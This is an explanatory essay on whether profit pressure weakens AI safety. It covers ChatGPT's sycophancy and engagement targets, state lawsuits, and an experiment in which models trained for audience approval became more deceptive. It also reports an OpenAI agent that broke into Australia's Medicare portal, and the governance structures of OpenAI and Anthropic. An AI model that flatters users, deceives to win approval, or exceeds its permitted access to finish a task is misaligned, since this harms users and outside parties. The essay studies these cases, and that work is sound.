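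The release is only moderate evidence that money caused the flattery. A charity that trained its chatbot on users' ratings could make the same mistake, because people reward flattery whether or not they pay for it. The flattery also turned out to be bad for business, since OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. Anthropic, which faces much the same commercial pressure, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

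OpenAI then replaced the widely mocked version with one from late March, which was less sycophantic but still too much so for Altman. An even earlier model would have flattered users less, but OpenAI accepted some sycophancy to keep the March version's improvements in maths, science and coding.

### Measuring whether users come back

Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the New York Times that some colleagues objected in early 2023 when OpenAI began tracking how often people used its systems. He said they objected because they had until then judged a system by how impressive the research was. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

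OpenAI's spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people come back to things they find useful. That is often true, but the measure doesn't distinguish usefulness from dependence. Someone who settles a worry in one conversation and doesn't return counts for less than someone who brings the same worry back every night.

Researchers at OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

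Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT, which sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been ill anyway, but nobody has published a comparison with similar people who don't use chatbots, so we can't work out how many.

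The best evidence of commercial pressure comes from October 2025, two months after OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered people less and challenged delusional ideas more. Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The managers therefore knew that making the chatbot safer had made it somewhat less popular, and they wanted to regain that popularity.

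We can't tell from the goal how they meant to reach it, since faster answers would also attract users. But in the same month Altman announced that customers could choose a friendlier personality and that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. OpenAI had banned developers from using its models for adult content in 2021, after its safety staff became worried about people's attachment to Replika, an app for creating AI companions. The company said it could relax its rules because it had dealt with the serious mental health problems. Some employees had argued since 2020 that adults should be free to choose, so competition wasn't the only reason to lift the ban.

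### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update before ChatGPT carried advertisements, so its wish for users to return can't have depended on advertising. Advertising could strengthen that wish, because it changes how much the company earns from each extra conversation.

Suppose a conversation costs OpenAI 1 cent in computing power and an advertisement brings in 3 cents. The company would lose $1 on 100 more conversations with a subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee, but gain $2 on 100 more with a free user who sees one advertisement in each. OpenAI still has some reason to encourage subscribers to form a habit, since people cancel services they rarely use, but beyond that point it makes more money if they use ChatGPT less. More than 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay, so the incentive to increase free use could become very important.

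Advertising also gives a company a reason to recommend whatever its advertisers sell. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it promised that advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers and that it would keep them away from children and sensitive subjects such as mental health. It also said that it didn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent. A target for daily users is compatible with that statement, because a person who asks one question a day counts as much as one who talks for six hours.

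There is little evidence yet on whether OpenAI has kept these promises or whether advertising has changed the product. A fairly simple test would be to ask the same questions from free accounts with advertisements and paid accounts without them, and compare how often the answers favour advertisers or encourage the user to continue the conversation.

### The lawsuits by eight states

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' main claim is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also say OpenAI used flattery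 and imitations of human emotion to increase engagement and make people dependent.

Florida had brought a similar case in June, alleging that OpenAI and Altman put commercial benefits before users' safety, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The eight states that sued in October share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so their cases are closer to one accusation than to eight separate investigations.

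OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). He acknowledged that no system is perfect and mentioned parental controls and break reminders. OpenAI also offered to work with states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry. It had released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections in August 2026, so some of the allegations may concern a product that has since changed. According to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, the states answer that extra safeguards don't prove the chatbot is now safe enough.

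No court has yet ruled on the states' allegations. Even if the states win, the verdicts may not settle whether profit was the cause, because a court can find that a company misled parents without deciding why. The cases could still produce better evidence, since the states' lawyers can demand internal documents and question managers under oath. The states also want to recover profits that OpenAI made from young users who came to harm, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Calculating those profits would require working out how much these users were worth to the company.

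### Training models to win an audience

Experiments can test the effect of competitive pressure without relying on guesses about what executives were thinking. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win customers, votes or attention and measured whether the models became less honest. The title refers to a Scott Alexander essay in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice things they value.

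El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training had three steps:

1. The model read a real product description, a congressional candidate's biography or a news article, and wrote two sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts about it.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by the model GPT-4o-mini but each with a different life story, commented on the two messages and chose one.
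3. El and Zou trained the model to write more messages like the one the majority chose.

In one version of the training, the model learned only from the winning message. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments, by minimising

loss = −log *P*(*w*) − Σ log *P*(*c*ᵢ)

Here *P*(*w*) is the probability the model gives to the winning message, *P*(*c*ᵢ) is the probability it gives to person *i*'s comment, and the sum covers all twenty people. The formula doesn't depend on whether the message is true, although El and Zou told the models to stick to the facts.

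They then tested the trained models on 1,024 new items for each task. A larger model, GPT-4o, compared each message with the original material and looked for false claims. With text feedback, the results were:

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
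| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Dishonesty increased in five of the six rows. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the description didn't mention the material. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the election task and encouraged more unsafe behaviour on social media.

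The increases sound larger in the paper's summary. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, or about three more false posts in every hundred. Llama's 14% rise in misleading sales pitches is about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. The summary also pairs some gains and harms that didn't occur together. For elections, it lists Llama's gain in votes alongside Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

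Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly any more successful, so it can't have learned that lying increases sales. Some of the increase in misleading pitches might come from the extra training itself. El and Zou could check this by training another copy of each model on randomly chosen messages and seeing whether it also became less honest.

The biggest limitation is that the audience was simulated. El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained version of Llama and one by the untrained version. Participants preferred the trained version's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result, but they never received the product. A customer whose silicone case arrives in hard plastic can return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator, and the models faced none of these consequences.

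El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and location rather than by life stories. On average, the models won over this audience by at least as large a margin as the first. Misleading sales pitches and populism increased again, by 18% and 19%, but disinformation in the election task didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. A model can therefore become more persuasive without becoming more dishonest in every way, depending on what its audience likes.

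The experiment makes OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update more plausible, because in both cases developers rewarded approval and got behaviour they hadn't asked for. It doesn't show how often companies let this happen. OpenAI's training service blocked El and Zou from training a model on election material, though they found no similar barrier for sales or social media.

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

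In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem. The team never received that share. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

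Later that year OpenAI told a group of US senators that the promise had always covered safety work across the company. The original announcement gives this some support, since OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had announced the promise together with the new team, and people inside and outside the company generally thought the computing power was for that team. The eight states now cite the promise as one of the ways OpenAI gave a false impression of safety.

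The pledge was also much smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, OpenAI pledged 20, which would be only 1% of its computing power if it later had 2,000 units. In 2026 OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that alignment takes a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). If OpenAI's definition of alignment is similar to its 2023 one, it now devotes far more computing power to this work than it promised.

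Leike was in a good position to know why the team was short of chips, and his explanation makes commercial sense, because OpenAI couldn't use the same chips to study superintelligence and to serve ChatGPT's rapidly growing audience. However, the board crisis of November 2023, in which Sutskever first supported Altman's removal, may also have weakened the position of the team's leaders. Leike then joined Anthropic, another company that sells AI, so he presumably didn't think commercial pressure always defeats safety research.

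We might know more if earlier staff had felt free to speak. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI says it never took anyone's shares, and it dropped the threat after the press reported it. But the threat gave staff a good reason to keep quiet, so the scarcity of complaints before then is weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

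### Grades for company safety

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks outside experts to grade companies' safety practices. In its December 2025 grades, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, including Meta, xAI and Alibaba, got a D or lower. None of the eight got better than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans.

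OpenAI and Anthropic ranked above Meta and Alibaba even though they were losing money and depended on investors, while Meta and Alibaba could pay for plenty of safety work out of large, profitable businesses. This suggests that shortage of money isn't the main cause of carelessness. The worries OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders had about AI probably explain more of the difference than the companies' finances do. The grades also reward openness, since the experts rely heavily on what companies publish. For example, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any tests for dangerous capabilities, so outsiders can't tell whether it ran any.

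The low marks for controlling superhuman AI are consistent with the view that companies neglect dangers their customers haven't experienced. But the marks would also be low if nobody, with or without a profit motive, knew how to control such AI.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament:

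| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public address for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later |

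OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The first delay seems to have been a failure of monitoring, since the company found the breach only by looking back through billions of records of its agents' activity. The second delay is more suspicious because OpenAI already knew about the breach. New Australian laws give companies 72 hours to disclose an intrusion.

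OpenAI had commercial reasons to avoid a scandal. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the company was a partner in one of several very large data centres that needed the Australian government's approval. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Altman in California in early September to discuss working together. By then OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for at least two weeks. No published document shows that Altman knew, or that anyone held back the news because of the meeting or the data centres.

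Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the Australian inquiry a different explanation. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so contacted their technical counterparts, which was "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The email fits this account. Oddly, it reported a break-in by OpenAI's own agent the way a researcher would report a flaw in someone else's software, describing a security vulnerability and offering a briefing and evidence.

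The Australian government was slow too. After OpenAI's email arrived, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, although Services Australia had no profits to protect. Bureaucratic muddle can therefore cause such delays, though it explains a nine-day delay more easily than a 29-day one.

OpenAI had been much quicker in July, when its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility about a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But Hugging Face had already caught the intrusion, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long.

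We would expect this difference if markets protect customers better than they protect outsiders. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) also argues that they do. When users complained about flattery, OpenAI changed ChatGPT within days. Medicare wasn't paying OpenAI, hadn't noticed the breach and couldn't take its business elsewhere. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and so has an interest in showing that the market needs help from insurers.

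Political pressure seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the breach's direct effects were minor but called it "completely unacceptable". The government now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had begun monitoring models in real time during tests and had reported a later hack to New South Wales within 48 hours.

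### When companies accepted a cost

Companies have also made decisions that are hard to explain if they always put revenue first. With GPT-5, OpenAI made its chatbot less flattering even though many people liked the flattery, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the children's charity Common Sense Media, found that the new model was better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

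After Raine's parents sued in August 2025, OpenAI added further protections, including searching conversations for signs of self-harm and alerting parents when a child seemed to be in danger. The lawsuit probably sped up this work but can't have started all of it, because OpenAI's head of safety systems had presented plans for protecting vulnerable users in June. Still, a company that adds safeguards after a lawsuit may be protecting its profits. If so, the pursuit of profit can lead to safer products when victims can sue.

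Companies have taken similar precautions against harms that hadn't happened. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Such safeguards cost money and annoy some legitimate customers. Developers have also held back models they could have sold, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. In 2026 OpenAI paused deployment of a model designed for long tasks while it improved the model's alignment and added safeguards.

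Some of this restraint was good business, since few companies would want to buy an agent that might hack a stranger's computers to finish a task. A delay is better evidence of principle when the product already works well for its buyers and mainly endangers other people, as with Mythos, although fear of blame may still play a part.

### Spending figures and non-commercial developers

To find out whether competition reduces safety work, we would want to know how much each company spends on it and how that spending changes when a rival gets ahead. Companies don't publish comparable figures, and they could reasonably disagree about what to count. Suppose a company uses 3% of its computing power for research on controlling future models, 2% for testing dangerous capabilities and 10% for training its current model to follow instructions. It could report that 3%, 5% or 15% of its computing power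 goes to safety.

Percentages can also mislead when a company's total computing power changes. If the total grows tenfold while the share for safety falls from 20% to 10%, the company uses five times as much computing power for safety as before. That is an improvement if making AI safe remains equally difficult, but it may not be enough if new models become dangerous faster than researchers learn to control them.

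We also lack a good comparison with developers that don't seek profit. No charity or government openly runs a frontier developer with hundreds of millions of users. Swiss public universities released a language model called Apertus in 2025, but it is much less capable and far less widely used than the leading commercial models, so its developers have never faced most of the decisions that OpenAI has.

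We can't tell from OpenAI's history how a non-profit with ChatGPT's audience would have behaved. In February 2019, while still a non-profit, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November, after creating a for-profit arm and finding no strong evidence of misuse. But GPT-2 had no paying customers waiting for it, so OpenAI lost very little by delaying. OpenAI's legal form, most of its staff and the power of its models have also changed since then.

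## Whether a company's legal form can hold profit in check

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected investors to press for profit at the expense of safety, so they adopted unusual legal structures to resist that pressure. OpenAI's structure failed publicly in 2023, and the company has since replaced it. Anthropic's hasn't yet faced a comparable crisis.

### OpenAI as a charity with investors

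OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, so it had no owners to pay profits to. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations, far too little for the computing power its researchers wanted.

In 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by OpenAI's non-profit, that could accept investment but limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get anything beyond that. One who invested $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion.

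A cap on investors' returns makes huge gambles less attractive. Suppose a company can choose a cautious plan that is certain to return 20 times the investors' money, or a reckless one with a 10% chance of returning 1,000 times and a 90% chance of returning nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns 100 times the investment on average, so investors prefer it. With a cap of 100 times, it returns only 10 times on average, so they prefer the cautious plan. But a cap this high makes no difference to ordinary decisions. An investor who hopes to make five times their money has as much reason to want a quick release as any other shareholder.

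The stronger safeguard was the non-profit's board, whose directors had no duty to increase investors' profits. According to TIME, Altman had helped design the structure so that OpenAI could build powerful AI without the market's worst incentives.

### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who resigned in protest.

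The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they could not make the staff stay. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion. After five days the board gave in and Altman returned. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

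*Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Harvard Law Review survey, calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders" because they may care more about profit than about the social mission. OpenAI's staff had other reasons to object when the board fired Altman. Many admired him, and the board had told them almost nothing about why it fired him.

The crisis is a poor test of whether a board can put safety before profit, because the directors never said they were preventing a dangerous release. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for OpenAI and attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, rather than to concerns about product safety or finances. The crisis is better evidence that a board with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to do so if the staff and the main supplier of money and computing power side with him.

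Buterin called the old structure an "abject failure" because it gave a few people unaccountable power. The more common complaint is nearly the opposite, that the investors won, but both can be true. Four people could try to remove the head of a very influential company without explaining themselves to anyone. Because they answered to nobody, they also had no members or voters to support them when the investors fought back.

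### The 2025 conversion and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024, OpenAI's need for capital led it to propose becoming a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit would own shares but no longer have control. Some investors had made part of their funding conditional on a restructuring. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, could object because they supervise charities. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control.

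The conversion took effect on October 28, 2025. OpenAI abolished the caps on investors' returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. The foundation can appoint and dismiss the company's directors. The attorneys general also obtained several conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' interests.
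- A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must be people who don't sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

At the time of the conversion, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising themselves. The requirement for separate directors addressed this weakness. Two outsiders can ask awkward questions, but the other directors can still outvote them.

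The foundation also has a financial reason to favour growth. Under the old caps, it would have collected most of the money only if OpenAI had become extremely successful. Now it gains whenever the shares rise, and a delay that lowers their price leaves it with less to spend on its charitable work.

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it, sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. He lost in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to their donors. Musk was also an awkward defender of the charity because he had started a competitor. The attorneys general had more influence on the new structure through negotiation than Musk had through his lawsuit.

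### What Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation

Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, created the public benefit corporation in 2013. The directors of one must balance three things: shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by what the company does, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", as quoted in CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*

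The company must set standards for judging its progress towards this benefit and report on it at least every two years, but it doesn't have to hire an independent auditor. Directors are safe from legal liability if they make an informed decision, have no personal interest in it, and consider all three things. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

Only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. For a company as large as Anthropic, 2% would cost about $30 billion, but a charity or a group of worried employees pooling their shares could reach $2 million. Those suing would still have to persuade a judge that the directors had failed to balance the three interests at all, which is much harder than showing that they had balanced them badly. CNA notes that there are very few court rulings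 to go by. Etsy, the online marketplace, gave this uncertainty as one reason for not converting in 2017.

People harmed by the company's decisions have no such right unless they also own enough shares. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the legal form was "a flexibility, not a mandate" and that he knew of no way for the public to enforce the mission.

The flexibility matters most when someone tries to buy the company. In 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that a public benefit corporation, unlike an ordinary company, doesn't have to accept the highest reasonable price. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, has said that the form exists to avoid situations like Musk's purchase of Twitter. Anthropic's directors could turn down a rich buyer they considered reckless, but they could also accept the offer.

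The form has little history at this scale. Listed companies that use it include the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. If Warby Parker's directors pay too little attention to eye health, customers can buy glasses elsewhere, and people outside the company face little danger.

### Anthropic's board, seat by seat

Public benefit law doesn't determine who chooses the directors, and shareholders normally do. Anthropic's founders thought this would leave the mission too weak, so in 2023 they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who own no shares in the company and elect part of its board. According to Boston 25 News, the filing for Anthropic's share sale describes seven seats:

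| Seats | Who chooses the director | Limit on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust | The trust can elect and remove these directors itself |
| 3 | Other shareholders | The founders cast 50.1% of the votes |
| 1 | The trust nominates | The board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and to any removal |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, like much of the coverage, describes Anthropic's trust as able to elect and remove a majority of the board. That is true only if we count the seventh seat as one the trust elects, and the founders are expected to control the nominating committee.

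Suppose the trustees want to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive, and the three directors elected by shareholders support him. The trustees can fill their three seats with people who agree with them, but they need a fourth vote. If the seventh director supports Amodei, the trustees can't remove that director without the committee's consent. If the seventh seat is empty, the board splits three to three and Amodei stays. The founders can't install an ally in that seat on their own, because only the trust can nominate someone. Each side can therefore block the other's choice for the seventh seat, and a deadlock favours the people already running the company.

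The trust's power over Anthropic's board is the legal reason a founder can sit on the nominating committee, which limits that power. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally expects independent directors to make nominations, but it exempts companies that a single body controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee.

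The founders vote through Founder LLC, which owns a single share that always carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. The seven founders decide by majority how to use those votes, so any four of them can control the decision, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Four OpenAI directors were also enough to remove Altman, and Buterin's objection to concentrated power applies here. Anthropic's founders are in a stronger position than OpenAI's directors were, because they run the company and its staff know them.

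Unlike the trustees, the founders also have a great deal of money at stake. Each holds about 243 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the public offering price. Even after giving away 80%, as they have promised, each would keep about $4 billion.

Their control ends about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The board will then divide into three groups, with one elected each year. Someone who bought most of the ordinary shares would need more than one election to replace most of the directors, and the trust would still fill its own seats.

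### What the trust can and cannot do

Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees also get advance notice of certain important decisions and can ask Anthropic for information and resources. The company can refuse these requests in some cases, for instance to protect customers' secrets or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. Morley and his co-authors were Anthropic's outside lawyers and helped to design the arrangement, so they had good reason to present it favourably.

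The trustees can't give orders to managers. Soon after the OpenAI crisis, an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President" or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds the same limit in the 2026 filing. If the trustees think a model is too dangerous to release, they can ask their elected directors to oppose the release, and replace those who won't. Gadinis notes that this takes effort and that the trustees may not be able to remove a majority of directors.

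Anthropic's trustees have been slow to use the power they have. In May 2024 TIME reported, from Anthropic's incorporation documents, that the trust would be able to elect three of the five directors by that November. Anthropic didn't announce that the trust's appointees were a majority until April 14, 2026, about 17 months after that November and two months after the company dropped its commitment to pause.

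Even then, outsiders struggled to work out which directors the trust had chosen. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first assumed that Chris Liddell, a former White House official, gave the trust's directors their majority. He later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei towards it. In May, the software executive Jay Kreps, one of the directors chosen by the trust, left the board. By Kingston's count, three of the remaining directors were elected by the trust and three by shareholders.

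The trustees' backgrounds have also changed. The first five included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, who left in 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. In 2026, before the share sale, Kingston could find only three trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy expert, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve. None of them specialises in keeping AI under control, and thezvi describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. But Bernanke endorsed a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, so a trustee can take the danger seriously without being an engineer.

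Shareholders can also change the trust without its consent. Under the 2023 rules, a large enough majority of them could rewrite the trust's powers, and the required majority would grow over time. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects investors from the trustees. thezvi reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. Trustees who know this will presumably be selective about which disputes they pursue, particularly with the founders.

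### The company's case for its design

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic acknowledges that public benefit law lets directors balance public interests against shareholders' returns, but doesn't make them answerable to the public or give them any incentive to strike that balance. The trustees are supposed to provide both the accountability and the incentive. They own no shares, so they lose nothing when a director votes to delay a profitable model, and that director keeps the seat only if the trustees approve.

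The founders also wanted a company that investors would trust with billions of dollars. During the OpenAI crisis, investors and customers kept asking Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. OpenAI's directors could remove the chief executive in an afternoon, while Anthropic's trustees would first have to change the board. Amodei told TIME that these checks and balances made a similar collapse much less likely.

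Gillian Hadfield, who discussed the trust with Anthropic while the company was designing it, was less sure. She told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis at Anthropic. The features that reassure investors also weaken the trust in an emergency. If a dangerous release were a week away, replacing directors might take too long.

The case for going slowly is that nobody had tried this before, and a badly designed trust with sweeping powers could do a lot of damage. Morley and colleagues call Anthropic's trust a "modest experiment", but that description would be easier to accept if the company had said what result would count as failure.

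### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic is unusually frank with investors about the possible conflict between its mission and their returns. It warns in the filing that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, that its board may not resolve conflicts in shareholders' favour, and that its decisions may lower the value of the shares the public can buy. It also lists catastrophic and existential risks to society among the dangers of advanced AI.

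These warnings are legally useful because someone who bought the shares after reading them would find it hard to complain later that Anthropic had put safety first. But a company has good reason to print every warning its lawyers can think of, so they are weak evidence of how often it expects to give up money. Anthropic is also cautious about what it promises. The phrase "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in 318 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times, but Anthropic says it can't assure anyone that it will achieve that purpose. thezvi thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

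The filing also describes commercial pressures that don't come from shareholders' votes. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can stop spending at any time. The company must also pay for computing capacity it has already ordered. Even if its founders can't lose a shareholder vote, the company can still run short of money, and they might then relax a safeguard without any investor asking them to.

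Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor, expects this sort of pressure to come from competitors, including Chinese open-weight models with fewer restrictions. She asks whether American companies will "start to rethink some of those guardrails". She also worries that people in Silicon Valley may be so convinced their work helps humanity that they don't ask the right questions about it. If Anthropic's directors believed that a faster release would cure diseases sooner, they could sincerely record a profitable decision as a public benefit.

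Gadinis is more hopeful about one effect of selling shares to the public. Investors and journalists will ask more questions, and Anthropic will have to publish more. He thinks this scrutiny could restrain the company as much as its other arrangements do. Scrutiny helps only with things that outsiders know to ask about, but the trust's critics had been asking for basic facts about its powers for years, and the filing supplied many of them.

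### Guardians who do too little or too much

Shortly after Sam Altman returned to OpenAI, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School wrote that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". He and Lucian Bebchuk had argued in 2020 that directors generally put shareholders first because they are appointed by shareholders and are often paid partly in shares. Allowing these directors to help other people doesn't change either incentive.

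OpenAI's history supports him fairly well. In 2023 its board lost to people with money at stake, and two years later the company abolished its profit caps while raising very large sums. Anthropic's trust partly addresses the problem by taking the choice of some directors away from shareholders. But a frontier company needs new capital, and future investors can ask for changes before they supply it.

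Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, raise the opposite worry, that people who protect a mission may do too much. In their main example, Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to a separate board of independent directors, who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

The board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years. In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would stop its Israeli licensee from selling the ice cream. The decision hurt investors, as several US states sold their Unilever securities and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. It also failed to stop the sales, because Unilever then gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently.

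Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board put investors' money at risk and lost control, and many safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors. They think Anthropic has avoided this so far, perhaps because its shareholders can take away the trust's power, but that their ability to do so also makes the trust more likely to do too little.

These are only two cases, and in both the mission's guardians lost largely because the other side had more money and allies. Their defeats could equally be a reason to give guardians more power. The Ben & Jerry's directors also had a fairly good record before 2021. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes, which is relevant when weighing the account.

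Rivals can also take up any profitable opportunities that guardians at one or two companies refuse, as Fried and Reiter point out. A pause by one company has the same problem.

### Permitting directors to forgo profit and obliging them to

In Frazier (2026), *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Tallarita discusses what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Much depends on whether directors are required to give up profit or only allowed to.

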